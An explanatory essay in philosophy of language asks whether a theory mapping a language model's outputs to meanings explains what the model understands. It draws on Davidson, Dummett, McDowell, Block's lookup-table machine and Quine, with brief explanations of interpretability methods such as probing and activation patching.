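# Whether mapping a model's behaviour to meanings explains what the model understands

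## What a theory of meaning says, and what competence is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In the philosophy of language, a theory of meaning states what each sentence of a particular language means, usually by deriving the meaning from the sentence's words and structure. Philosophers developed such theories for human speakers, but anyone can write one for the sentences a model produces and check it against the model's behaviour. A theory that passes every check may explain what the model understands, or it may only describe the model's output systematically. Philosophers have debated the same question about human speakers since the 1970s.

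A user asks a model where Paris is, and the model answers, "Paris is in France." This sentence means that Paris is in France. That statement of its meaning sounds empty only because it is in the same language as the sentence. If it were in Japanese, a Japanese reader who knows no English could learn from it what the sentence means.

Why the sentence has that meaning is a separate question, since the same string of letters could have named a different town, or nothing at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes a semantic theory, which assigns meanings to expressions, from a metasemantic theory, which states the facts about a person or group that give their expressions those meanings. The entry compares this to the study of table manners. An anthropologist could record every act a community counts as rude without explaining how the community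 came to have those manners rather than others.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey a lively metasemantic dispute about these models. Bender and Koller argue that a model's outputs mean nothing, because a system trained on text alone never connects words with things. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that "Paris" in a model's output can refer to Paris through a chain of earlier human uses that leads back to the city. The two sides can agree completely on what "Paris is in France" means in English.

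An account of why a sentence has its meaning can be complete and still not settle whether the system that produced it understands it, or what that understanding, if any, would consist in. A station loudspeaker can play a recording of "Paris is in France", and the recording means that Paris is in France, though the loudspeaker understands nothing. Borg, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, similarly holds that the outputs of language models have meaning because they defer to the usage of a linguistic community, but that the models lack the original intentionality (the power to mean something without borrowing that meaning from others) that conscious understanding requires.

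### A theory for four sentences

The usual way of building a theory of meaning goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. *Truth and Meaning* (1967) starts from the fact that a speaker who has learned a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules can understand an unlimited number of sentences. A theory of meaning therefore has to show how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words.

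A theory can do this without assigning an object to every word as its meaning. Davidson's example is the phrase "the father of Annette". The theory needs only a rule that putting "the father of" in front of a name produces a phrase that refers to the father of the person named. A theorist could also assign an object to "the father of", but the rule explains what the whole phrase refers to without it.

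For whole sentences the natural target is a statement of the form "s means that p". The logic of "means that" is awkward, however, because replacing one true sentence with another after it can turn a truth into a falsehood. Davidson swept the phrase away and put in its place a form that the logician Alfred Tarski had used to define truth for formal languages:

*s* is true if and only if *p*

A description of a sentence replaces *s*, and a sentence stating the condition under which the described sentence is true replaces *p*. A theory of meaning whose theorems have this form is a truth theory. Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, gives a small one for a fragment of French, and Segal gives one for an invented language in *Truth and Meaning*, a survey that shares its title with Davidson's paper. The theory below follows the same pattern for a fragment of English with two names and two predicates.

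1. "Paris" refers to Paris.
2. "Tokyo" refers to Tokyo.
3. "is in France" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is in France.
4. "is a capital" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is a capital.
5. A sentence that consists of a name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

These are the axioms. The theorem for the model's answer follows in three steps:

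- By axiom 5, "Paris is in France" is true if and only if "is in France" is true of what "Paris" refers to.
- By axiom 1, "Paris" refers to Paris. So "Paris is in France" is true if and only if "is in France" is true of Paris.
- By axiom 3, "is in France" is true of Paris if and only if Paris is in France. So "Paris is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in France.

Nobody needs to know where Paris is to carry out this derivation. The theorem gives the condition under which the sentence is true, but not whether that condition holds. Here five axioms cover only four sentences, but with a hundred names and a hundred predicates, 201 axioms yield 10,000 theorems. Ludwig's fragment also has French phrases for "it is not the case that" and "and", which a speaker can apply repeatedly, so a handful of axioms covers infinitely many sentences.

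Someone who knows the theorems still doesn't quite know what the sentences mean. A theorem only links a sentence to a condition, and it would be true even if the two merely happened to match in truth value. Ludwig lists what else an interpreter must know, including what the axioms state, that they use words which translate the words they describe, and which derivations are the proper ones. With that knowledge, the interpreter can move from "is true if and only if" to "means that".

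The theory also doesn't explain what a country or a capital is to someone who lacks those concepts. Davidson acknowledged this limit. Discussing the phrase about Annette's father, he wrote that the task was to give the meanings of complex expressions on the basis of their parts, and that it did not include giving the meanings of the parts. He also gave the example "Bardot is good". A truth theory can include the theorem that this sentence is true if and only if Bardot is good, but the theorem uses the same word in the theorist's language, so whatever is puzzling about goodness remains unsolved. Modest and full-blooded theories differ over whether a theory of meaning may take concepts for granted in this way.

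### When the test is behaviour alone

Davidson regarded a theory of meaning as an empirical theory, to be tested by comparing some of its consequences with the facts. A theorist can run such a test on a language model by asking it whether Paris is in France, whether Paris is a capital, whether Tokyo is in France and whether Tokyo is a capital. If the model uses the words as the toy theory describes, has its geography right and answers truthfully, it should answer yes, yes, no and yes. If the theorist counts only such answers as evidence, her theory becomes a behavioural specification, which assigns meanings to a system's outputs and is tested only against what the system does.

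The qualification about geography matters because a model that answers that Tokyo is in France may be wrong about Tokyo, or it may use "is in France" in a nonstandard way, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. Davidson saw the same problem with human speakers: finding out what they mean requires knowing what they believe, and vice versa. He later called the task of working out both, without knowing either in advance, radical interpretation.

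Even a full set of right answers leaves many questions unanswered. Davidson considered a theory with the theorem that "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green. The theorem is true because snow is white and grass is green. He doubted that anyone could build a theory that produced this theorem and also gave correct results for every other sentence from its structure. If someone did, he added, the theory would lack nothing essential to meaning.

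Building one is easy for a fragment as small as the toy theory. In a swapped theory, "Paris" refers to Tokyo, "Tokyo" refers to Paris, "is in France" is true of whatever is in Japan, and the other two axioms are unchanged. "Paris is in France" is then true if and only if Tokyo is in Japan, which it is. "Tokyo is in France" is true if and only if Paris is in Japan, which it is not. The two sentences about capitals exchange truth conditions, and both remain true. The swapped theory therefore predicts yes, yes, no and yes, as the original does.

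Defenders of Davidson have an answer to this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that a deviant axiom affects the rest of the language and eventually conflicts with what speakers say while pointing at snow. The theorems should also hold as laws, not by accident. If Tokyo had been in Korea, "Paris is in France" would still have been true, and the swapped theorem gets this wrong. The reply is good, but it relies on evidence well beyond the four answers. It also concerns the choice between rival sets of meanings and does not explain how the model arrives at its answers, because the test checks only the theorems, and any other axioms that yielded the same theorems would also have passed.

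### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the standing capacity behind what a system does, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. A theory of meaning seems to describe competence, since it covers sentences nobody has yet uttered. But the evidence for it consists of performances, which Millière and Buckner treat as defeasible evidence, the kind that further facts can overturn. A system may perform well without the competence, or poorly despite having it.

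An earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024), describes a student who copies her test answers from a key she found on the internet. Her score is perfect, but it is not evidence of how well she understands the subject. A language model's score can be uninformative for the same reason if its training text contains the questions researchers later test it on, a problem called data contamination.

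A failed performance can also hide competence. The argument that all mammals can walk, whales are mammals, and therefore whales can walk is valid, since the conclusion follows from the premises. But people often reject such arguments because the conclusion is false. Language models make the same kind of mistake. Millière and Buckner cite evidence from Kim and colleagues (2025) that a model can contain machinery for syllogisms that works on any subject matter, and that factual knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override it. A tester who looked only at the wrong answers would conclude that the model lacked this capacity.

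Other cases are less clear. Standard models failed almost completely on certain tests of sentence structures absent from their training examples. Later work attributed these failures to accidental features of the benchmark, and models did much better once researchers had removed those features from the training data. Because these models had learned from different data, their success shows that this type of model can acquire the capacity, not that the models that failed already had it.

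### How a model arrives at the next word

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments with no meaning of their own. The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Positions in such a space can reflect relations between meanings. In Word2Vec, a 2013 system that turned words into vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to "queen".

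In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, with more weight on the relevant ones. In this way, the vector for "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy" can carry information about the class. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given "Paris is in", "France" should get a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

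The model's weights, the numbers that determine these steps, come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts them over a corpus of often trillions of words to improve the model's predictions. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and so cannot reason or understand. Someone who reasons this way mistakes the goal that shaped the system for a full description of what it does. Their point doesn't settle whether a given model has any particular capacity; researchers have to study the trained model to find out.

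Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain what the model does. A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for something, such as being a French city. A circuit is a set of connected internal components that carry out an identifiable computation. Millière and Buckner mention circuits for making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", where matching the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly give "is".

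To find out whether a model's internal activity contains certain information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the information from that activity. A probe might predict whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. An experimenter can test whether it does by altering the activity and observing the effect on the model's behaviour. Lasri and colleagues (2022), whose work Millière and Buckner describe, erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activity and found that the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.

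Activation patching interferes differently, by replacing part of the internal activity in one run with activity from another. An experimenter might run a model on "Paris is in" and on "Tokyo is in", copy the activity at one place in the network from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, and see whether the prediction moves from "France" towards "Japan". If it does, the activity at that place helps determine which country the model names. Repeating this at many places gives a rough map of where in the network the difference between the two cities affects the prediction.

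### Two answers

This leaves open whether an explanation of understanding needs such a map. An observer can use the same theorems to predict what a speaker will say, or to state the knowledge that enables the speaker to say it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates the difference with a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations of physics correctly describe her movements, but she need not know them. Likewise, a truth theory might correctly describe what a speaker or a language model says without the speaker or model knowing the theory.

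One view is that specifying a model's behaviour is enough to explain what it understands. Suppose a theory assigns the right meaning to everything the model says, including new sentences, and holds up however widely we test it. On this view, having the competence is nothing more than fitting the theory. The model's internal workings might interest engineers, but the explanation wouldn't need them.

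The other answer is that the specification describes what has to be explained but does not explain it. Those who hold this view want to know what makes the theory true of the model. Some look inside the model for a structure that corresponds to the axioms and produces the answers. Others want an account of what it is to have the concept of a country or a capital, since the toy theory used these concepts in its axioms without explaining them.

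## Modest and full-blooded theories of meaning

The toy theory takes the concept of a capital for granted. The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought this a serious fault in a theory of meaning. He introduced the terms "modest" and "full-blooded" in *What Is a Theory of Meaning?*, a lecture published in 1975, and published a second part in 1976.

A modest theory of meaning interprets a language for someone who already has the concepts it expresses. A full-blooded theory also explains the concepts behind the language's primitive terms, the words that have axioms of their own. The toy theory is modest because it has an axiom for "is a capital" but doesn't explain the concept of a capital. Dummett held that a satisfactory theory had to be full-blooded. In *Should We Be Modest?*, Özaltun (2022) reconstructs his reasons and the debate that followed.

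Modest and full-blooded theorists can agree on the general form of a theory of meaning. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, describes a form associated with both Davidson and Dummett. Its syntactic part sorts the basic expressions into kinds and determines which combinations are grammatical, and its semantic part has finitely many axioms that characterise what the basic expressions mean. The two sides disagree over whether an axiom such as the one for "is a capital" is enough on its own, or whether the theory must also explain what it is for a speaker to know it.

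Dummett (1991), in *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*, agreed that it would be asking too much for a full-blooded theory to supply every concept to a reader who began with none, since she would need some concepts to understand the words of any explanation. He restated the distinction so that a full-blooded theory explains what having the concepts consists in, even to a reader who already has them all. Such a reader may still lack this explanation, just as most people who can count would struggle to say what being able to count involves. A modest theory omits it, on the assumption that she doesn't need it.

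Dummett wanted a full-blooded theory because he believed that philosophers could best explain thought by explaining how sentences express it, and that this would work only if the explanation did not take the thoughts for granted. In *Is the "Bottom-Up" Approach from the Theory of Meaning to Metaphysics Possible?*, Gaifman (1996) describes a larger ambition, in which the theory of meaning becomes the cornerstone of philosophy and answers metaphysical questions. He concludes that this approach is not possible. But Dummett's complaint against modest theories doesn't depend on that ambition, because one can doubt that a theory of meaning will settle any metaphysical questions and still want it to explain what understanding is.

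### From a translation manual to a truth theory

The argument against modest theories has two premises:

1. A theory of meaning must be a theory of understanding, which explains both what speakers know when they know a language and what it is for them to know it.
2. A modest theory states what speakers know but does not explain what it is for them to know it.

It follows that a modest theory is not an adequate theory of meaning. Dummett illustrated the second premise with the philosopher W. V. Quine's idea of a translation manual, a set of rules for turning the sentences of one language into sentences of another. A manual that pairs "Paris is in France" with a Japanese sentence is useful to someone who reads Japanese, but someone who knows neither language could memorise the entire manual and still understand neither. As Özaltun explains, the manual only shows how to master a second language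 once one has mastered a first, so it doesn't explain mastery itself.

A truth theory does more than a translation manual, because its theorems use the sentence on the right-hand side instead of just mentioning it. They state a condition in the world, whereas the manual gives another string of words. But this helps only readers who understand the sentence used. Dummett's example is the axiom "'Moses' refers to Moses". Anyone who knows that "Moses" is a name with a bearer can see that this axiom is true, even if she has never heard of Moses. But she doesn't know what the axiom states, so she can't yet use the name.

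To be useful, a theory of meaning has to attribute to speakers knowledge of what its axioms state. Normally, someone who understands a sentence and knows that it is true also knows what it states. Dummett pointed out that a theory of meaning can't explain speakers' knowledge this way without circularity, because it is meant to explain what understanding a sentence involves.

A defender of modest theories could reject the first premise. Dummett reported that Davidson did something like this in his later writings, where he no longer said that speakers know a theory of meaning, only that someone who did know it could speak the language. Dummett asked why anyone would describe a practical skill so indirectly when they could simply describe what competent speakers are able to do. Dummett kept the first premise because of how people interpret one another. A listener works out why someone said something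 by considering what the speaker takes her words to mean. When a foreigner with shaky English says something rude, people suspect a mistake, though they would suspect an insult if a native speaker said it. Any account of conversation therefore has to include understanding, and a theory of meaning that ignored it would leave out part of its subject.

### Showing understanding in use

Dummett tries to supply the missing explanation with the manifestation requirement, which requires a theory of meaning to describe how a speaker manifests all the knowledge it attributes to her, both in what she says and in how she responds to others. In his view, describing how she manifests the knowledge is the same as saying what it consists in.

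The requirement avoids the circle and also preserves Dummett's view, taken from Wittgenstein, that meaning is observable in how people use language. If the meaning of a word depended on something that no use of it could reveal, a listener could only guess what a speaker meant. Dummett thought this was a mistaken description of conversation, because people ordinarily understand what others say without forming theories about their minds.

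Dummett argued that understanding a language is more than a skill like swimming. He recalled a P. G. Wodehouse character who is asked whether she can speak Spanish and replies that she doesn't know, because she has never tried. That reply would make sense about swimming if half of all people could swim by instinct, as dogs can, but it could never make sense about Spanish. People who can't swim know what swimming is and can try to do it, while someone who knows no Spanish wouldn't know what to do in order to try. Learning a language is mostly learning what to do, which Dummett counted as knowledge.

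Speakers can't put most of this knowledge into words. Some of it is implicit, meaning that they could recognise a statement of it. Someone who spells "fitting" with a double "t" and "crediting" with a single one may be unable to state the rule, but would probably accept it on hearing that the consonant doubles only after a short, stressed vowel. Dummett didn't think that speakers could know a whole theory of meaning in this way, because most competent speakers would not understand it, and those who did would argue about whether it was correct. He therefore described the theory as a systematic arrangement of what speakers know, though they don't know it in that systematic form. *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* examines a difficulty for this position, which is how speakers could follow a theory as a rule if they know it only implicitly, and argues that Dummett's answer rests on a confusion.

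In his earlier work, Dummett called a theory of meaning a theoretical representation of a practical ability. On this view, the theorist pretends that the speaker knows the theory in order to break her ability down into smaller ones. By 1991 he thought that the speaker's knowledge was real, but he still held that a theorist who ascribes knowledge of an axiom to her must say what she does that shows it.

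### The word "square" in each kind of theory

An axiom for "square" in the style of the toy theory would read as follows:

"is square" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is square.

The axiom for "square", together with a name for a tile and the rule for combining names with predicates, yields the theorem that the sentence calling the tile square is true if and only if the tile is square. A theorist could instead define a square as a flat figure with four equal straight sides and four right angles. This would help a reader who knew about sides and angles but didn't know the word "square". The theory would still be modest, because it would leave "side", "equal" and "right angle" unexplained.

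The modest theorist might reply that children have the concept before they have the word. A child too young to talk may sort square blocks from round ones, and learning English would then only require her to attach the word "square" to a concept she already had. Dummett called this the conception of language as a code, and Özaltun reports that he used the same example against it. He granted that the child has the concept, in the sense that she can tell square things from others. But she shows that she has attached the word to it by calling square things "square", which is the use of the word that the theory was supposed to explain.

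We can't explain the word's meaning just by supposing that the child links it to an inner symbol for squares. Her ability to sort blocks doesn't show that she has such a symbol, and if she did, we would still have to explain why it stood for squares. Dummett added that a concept can't simply come to mind when someone hears a word, the way a tune or a remembered face can.

The modest theory has a worse problem if the child first acquires the concept by learning the word. Her understanding of "square" would consist in knowing what the axiom states. To know that, she must have the concept of a square, and she has the concept only because she understands "square". Dummett made this argument about the word "sheep" and thought there could be no clearer example of a circular explanation. A theorist who assumes that the concept came first can at least promise to explain it later by other means, though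 a modest theory never provides that explanation.

A full-blooded theory would describe the use of the word. Dummett divided the use of a statement into two parts, which correspond to the speaker's questions "When should I use it?" and "What can I do with it?" For "square", this means roughly that a speaker who understands the word can call a tile square after looking at it, and can check its sides and corners if someone disagrees. When someone else tells her that a tile is square, she can infer that it will still fit its space after a quarter turn, and that she needs to measure only one side to know the length of all four.

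The second part matters because using a word in the right circumstances isn't enough. Dummett described an infant who has learned to say "Doggie" when he sees a dog. When his mother says "Doggie" in the next room, he does not take her to be telling him that a dog is there. He has a trained response but no linguistic knowledge yet. A child who said "square" on seeing squares but could do nothing with another person's report of one would be in the same position.

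In the toy theory, the axiom for the name "Paris" is that it refers to Paris. A full-blooded account would be far longer. According to Dummett, the use of a place name depends on people's ability to travel to the place and know when they have arrived, which in turn depends on maps, railways and road signs. For famous places it also depends on some history, since a person who had never heard of the Roman Empire or the papacy would not fully understand "Rome". He doubted that anyone knows everything that determines the use of such a name, and held that nothing written in a book could replace knowing how the practices work.

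Someone who wanted a full-blooded theory of a language model's understanding would need to test more than whether it called the right things "square". She might give it a tile's measurements and ask whether the tile is square, or tell it that the tile is square and see whether it used this to plan a floor. If the model accepts images, she could also show it tiles. These tests would all provide behavioural evidence. A behavioural specification could stop at predicting the model's answers, while a full-blooded theory would also explain why abilities like these amount to understanding the word.

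### Where Davidson belongs

Dummett originally used Davidson as his example of a modest theorist, but later withdrew the example. Davidson had said that his truth theory rested on evidence about which sentences speakers hold true and in what circumstances. In the 1975 lecture, Dummett treated this evidence as outside the theory. By 1991 he thought this was a mistake and that the evidence was part of the theory.

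Dummett explained the change with an account of names that he attributed to Wittgenstein. On this account, "Moses" refers to whichever one person makes most of the accepted statements about Moses true, such as that he grew up in a royal palace and led his people out of Egypt. A student of philosophy could accept this as a general account of names without knowing who Moses was supposed to be. But to know how to use the name, she must know what people accept about him. Likewise, Dummett now argued, someone who knows what Davidson's axioms state must know a large part of what speakers hold true. If so, Davidson's theory does specify what a speaker's knowledge consists in. A truly modest theory would be a truth theory required only to be correct.

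Özaltun, working mainly from the earlier papers, still presents Davidson's theory as fundamentally modest, and describes objections that apply whether it is called modest or full-blooded. One is that people don't always assent to sentences they know to be true, since they also joke, act and speak ironically. Another is that an observer can't always tell a disagreement about meaning from one about facts. For Dummett, the meaning of a word depends less on what usually prompts people to use it than on what they would accept as settling a dispute over it. For example, two people who disagree about whether a tile is square can measure it. An observer who only recorded when each of them said "square" could miss the importance of measuring.

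The same axioms, such as the five for Paris and Tokyo, can belong to either a modest or a full-blooded theory. The theory is modest if the theorist uses the model's answers only to check the axioms, and full-blooded if the theorist also says what in the model's use of "capital" constitutes knowing what the axiom states.

### McDowell's defence of modesty

The philosopher John McDowell accepted the label "modest" and argued that no theory of meaning could be more than modest. *In defence of modesty* (McDowell 1987) defines a modest theory as one that gives no account of the concepts expressed by a language's primitive terms. He uses "concept" for whatever any meaningful word, not only a predicate, contributes to the thoughts that sentences express.

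To explain those concepts without presupposing them, a theorist would have to describe how people speak without using the concepts to say what they are saying. McDowell argued that this leaves only bad options. Suppose that a tiler hands a tile to her workmate and says, "That one is square." The theorist may report that she tends to make certain sounds when tiles of a certain shape are in view. This is behaviourism, and it omits what makes her remark intelligent, since a trained parrot might fit the same description. The theorist may instead add a hypothesis about a mechanism inside the tiler that produces the sounds. But this would hide her meaning from the workmate and leave him to guess at it, when in fact he hears her say that the tile is square.

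Dummett required a theory of meaning to present speech as a rational activity, which rules out behaviourism, without turning our understanding of other people into a hypothesis about their minds. Özaltun explains that McDowell shared both aims but thought Dummett had made them unattainable by forbidding the theorist to mention what speakers say and think.

McDowell's solution is to reject the assumption that listeners start with mere sounds. He compared this assumption to an old theory of perception, in which people see only impressions and have to infer the world from them. On his view, a person who knows English hears what a speaker is saying, without first having to work it out from the sounds. A modest theory can describe speech in these terms without treating language as a code, because it doesn't suppose that thoughts lie hidden behind the words.

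McDowell's description is convincing for two people who share a language, but it transfers less easily to machines. A traveller also hears the meaning of a station loudspeaker's announcement without inferring it, so hearing meaning in an utterance can't by itself show that its source understands it. McDowell was describing speakers whom everyone already accepts as thinkers. Readers of a language model's output experience meaning just as immediately, but that doesn't settle whether the model understands.

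### Whether speech makes sense without its content

Dummett's 1991 book contains a possible answer to McDowell's dilemma, although the passage doesn't name McDowell. Dummett observed that we can make an unfamiliar social function or ceremony intelligible by describing it together with the institutions around it, without circularity and without a causal theory that predicts what each participant will do. He thought a theory of meaning should make speaking a language intelligible in the same way. It would present speakers as rational agents with reasons for what they say, so it would be neither behaviourist nor a hypothesis about inner mechanisms.

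The comparison with a ceremony may help McDowell more than Dummett. An anthropologist can explain a wedding by saying that two people promise to stay together and that the guests believe the promise is binding. She can describe what the participants think because she is explaining weddings, not thought. A theorist who has to explain every concept in a language can't use such descriptions.

McDowell pressed the difficulty in *Another Plea for Modesty* (1997). Özaltun finds a weaker and a stronger claim in the essay. The weaker claim is that we see speech as rational when we describe it by its content, and that nobody has shown that another kind of description would work as well. We describe speech this way when we say that the tiler told her workmate that the tile was square. If McDowell is making only the weaker claim, Dummett's project is merely unfinished. The stronger claim is that no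 other kind of description could show speech to be rational. Speech would stop being intelligible as a rational activity if we gave up the terms we ordinarily use to make sense of it.

The account of "square" given above illustrates the problem. On that account, a speaker can draw conclusions when someone tells her that a tile is square. To draw them, she must accept what she is told, which means coming to believe that the tile is square. The account therefore still relies on the concept, now as part of a belief. A theorist could try to remove the belief by listing what the speaker would do, but there is no fixed list, because her actions depend on what she wants and what else she believes. She might lay the tile, put it aside or look for a hexagonal one.

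Özaltun considers a compromise by the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck. A theorist could say only that the tiler uttered the sentence "That one is square," rather than that she told her workmate the tile was square. This still describes something she did on purpose, because a speaker who expresses a thought chooses her words, unlike a cyclist, who doesn't have to intend each small movement that keeps her upright. The compromise seems to give Dummett a way to describe speech as rational without stating its content. Özaltun objects that the tiler can choose her words only because she knows what they mean, so the description relies on the understanding of words that a full-blooded theory was supposed to explain.

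Özaltun concludes that no single way of describing speech can both present it as rational and support a full-blooded theory of the kind Dummett wanted. This seems right about the theories on offer, and the burden remains on Dummett's side, which has yet to give a satisfactory account of even one simple word. But we can still ask Dummett's question about what connects words to their content, because the two are different things even if, as Özaltun also says, listeners hear them together. McDowell thought the question lost its interest once we stopped picturing speech as mere sound. It still matters for language models, because people who agree about everything a model's sentences mean still disagree about whether the model understands them.

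### Two things a fuller theory could be

Dummett denied that a full-blooded theory must describe what happens inside a speaker. In the second part of his paper, published in 1976, he imagined a Martian who had learned a human language, and a robot that behaved in every way essential to speaking one. He wrote that we could credit either of them with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning as legitimately as we credit a human speaker with it, even if their internal mechanisms were entirely different from ours. The theory analyses what a speaker is able to do, and many mechanisms could give a speaker the same abilities.

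In 1991, Dummett still held that the mechanisms by which the mind stores knowledge do not concern philosophy. He regarded Chomsky's claim that speakers unconsciously know a complete theory of their language as a psychological hypothesis, to be judged as such. He thought philosophers should ask in what form a speaker's knowledge of her language is available when she needs it.

The book also describes a Martian observer who examines two chess players with remarkable instruments before a game and predicts every move. He doesn't realise that the players are rational agents trying to do something. Dummett argued that the Martian would not know what chess is, because he couldn't tell whether a move that nobody ever makes is illegal, legal but stupid, or brilliant but not yet thought of. Similarly, a Martian who could predict human speech this way would not know what a language is. Someone could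 therefore predict a system perfectly from its inner workings and still lack what a theory of meaning is meant to provide.

The 1991 book also makes the robot of 1976 a harder case, because Dummett insisted there that speaking is a conscious activity of rational agents and that any description of language must include this fact. A robot might produce all the right sentences and still leave people in doubt about whether it had reasons for producing them. Dummett could therefore be indifferent to mechanisms without treating every system with the right outputs as a speaker. In his view, any difference between a speaker and a mere producer of sentences doesn't depend on what the system is made of or how it stores information.

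A request for a fuller theory than a behavioural specification can therefore mean two things. Dummett wanted an account of what it is to have the concepts that the specification uses. Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, the philosophers who developed the idea of tacit knowledge of a meaning theory, were interested in the internal structure that produces the behaviour. A complete description of the abilities involved in understanding "square" would not describe the mechanism behind them, and a complete description of the mechanism would not show which of the abilities it produces are necessary for understanding the word.

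Dummett and McDowell were writing about people, so applying their distinction to mechanistic interpretability goes beyond what they claimed. Suppose researchers find a feature in a model that is active whenever a text or image concerns square things, and that altering it changes the model's answers about them. The researchers have learned something about how the model produces those answers. But the label "square" uses the concept of a square, just as the axiom did, and a reader must already have that concept to understand the label. Describing a mechanism makes their theory fuller, but it is still modest by Dummett's standard.

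## Identical outputs from different internal processes

Dummett's remark about the Martian and the robot suggests that two systems that behave alike have the same competence, whatever goes on inside them. The American philosopher Ned Block opened his argument against this idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by quoting the remark. He took Dummett to mean that internal processing matters only if it affects what a system does or could do.

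Block imagined that Martians trade with us and write for our journals, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from ours. He thought it would be chauvinistic to conclude that Martians can't think, but he denied that just any mechanism would do. He defended psychologism, the view that two systems could be exactly alike in their actual and potential behaviour while only one of them was intelligent, because they process information differently. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than other people.

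### A machine that looks up its answers

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block thought judges were too easy to fool. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had written a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. Block therefore considered a definition that needs no judge, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He specified a capacity because an intelligent person may choose to talk nonsense.

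Block then described a machine that satisfies the definition. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in an hour. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The user replies, and the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types its fourth. To keep the replies in character, the programmers could write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

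Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If he was right, the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

To support this verdict, Block pointed out that if the machine replies with a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and put it on the list. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. But Block thought a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as people do even though they owe much of theirs to their parents.

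The list would be no better if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers. Block's objection was that the machine only searched a list. He admitted that he couldn't say what richer kind of processing intelligence requires. But he thought he could reject the definition without knowing this, just as someone without a theory of life can reject a definition that counts paper clips as alive.

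Suppose the machine says in one conversation that Paris is in France, and in another that Paris is a capital. The two answers come from separate items on its list, and someone could delete either without affecting the other. The toy theory of Paris and Tokyo uses a single axiom for "Paris" in deriving the theorems for both sentences, but no part of the machine corresponds to that axiom.

### The size of the list

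A much smaller version of the machine could serve a user who can ask only the four questions about Paris and Tokyo. A sensible reply can depend on the whole conversation, since a person who hears the same question three times may get irritated. The machine therefore needs a reply for each possible sequence of questions. That means 4 replies for the first question, 4 × 4 = 16 for the second, 64 for the third, over a million for the tenth and about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ for the hundredth.

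For real conversation, Block used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also described a more economical machine that stores just one reply to each possible remark by the user. If the user makes fifty of the hundred remarks, there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

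Block argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, even if nobody could build it, because the definition was supposed to say what intelligence is, and a single conceivable exception refutes such a claim. Treating the definition as a law of human psychology would not avoid the problem, because the obstacles to building the machine come from physics, which limits how much information fits into a given space. If matter were infinitely divisible, people might have the same psychology as ours and the machine might fit inside a head. Block added that people get bored and misread things, so a machine with far fewer stored conversations and some of Weizenbaum's tricks might do as well as an ordinary person.

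The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition so that an intelligent system must respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answered that this accepts psychologism, since it adds a condition on the system's internal processing. He also doubted the change would exclude every unintelligent system. A computer might reproduce someone's replies without an exponential search, by calculating the movements of all the particles in her body. Block thought the computer would arguably not be thinking her thoughts, though he admitted he hadn't fully made the case.

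Block's reply works against defining intelligence as good conversation, but people can still treat good conversation as evidence of intelligence. No actual computer could store the full list of sensible conversations, so a language model that converses well for an hour must be doing something else. This argument relies on a fact about the model's internals, its limited storage. A tester who uses it must also allow for data contamination, since a model can memorise part of what it needs.

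### Rules that fit and rules that guide

Systems can also produce the same results by following different general rules, without storing any list. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English from different grammars, one an old-fashioned grammar that draws on Latin and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed that both grammars pick out the same infinite set of correct English sentences, and that the boys from both schools end up sounding alike.

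Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, since both describe it correctly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because a grammar must help cause behaviour to guide it. Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. By that standard, neither grammar guides the speech of native English speakers, although both fit it.

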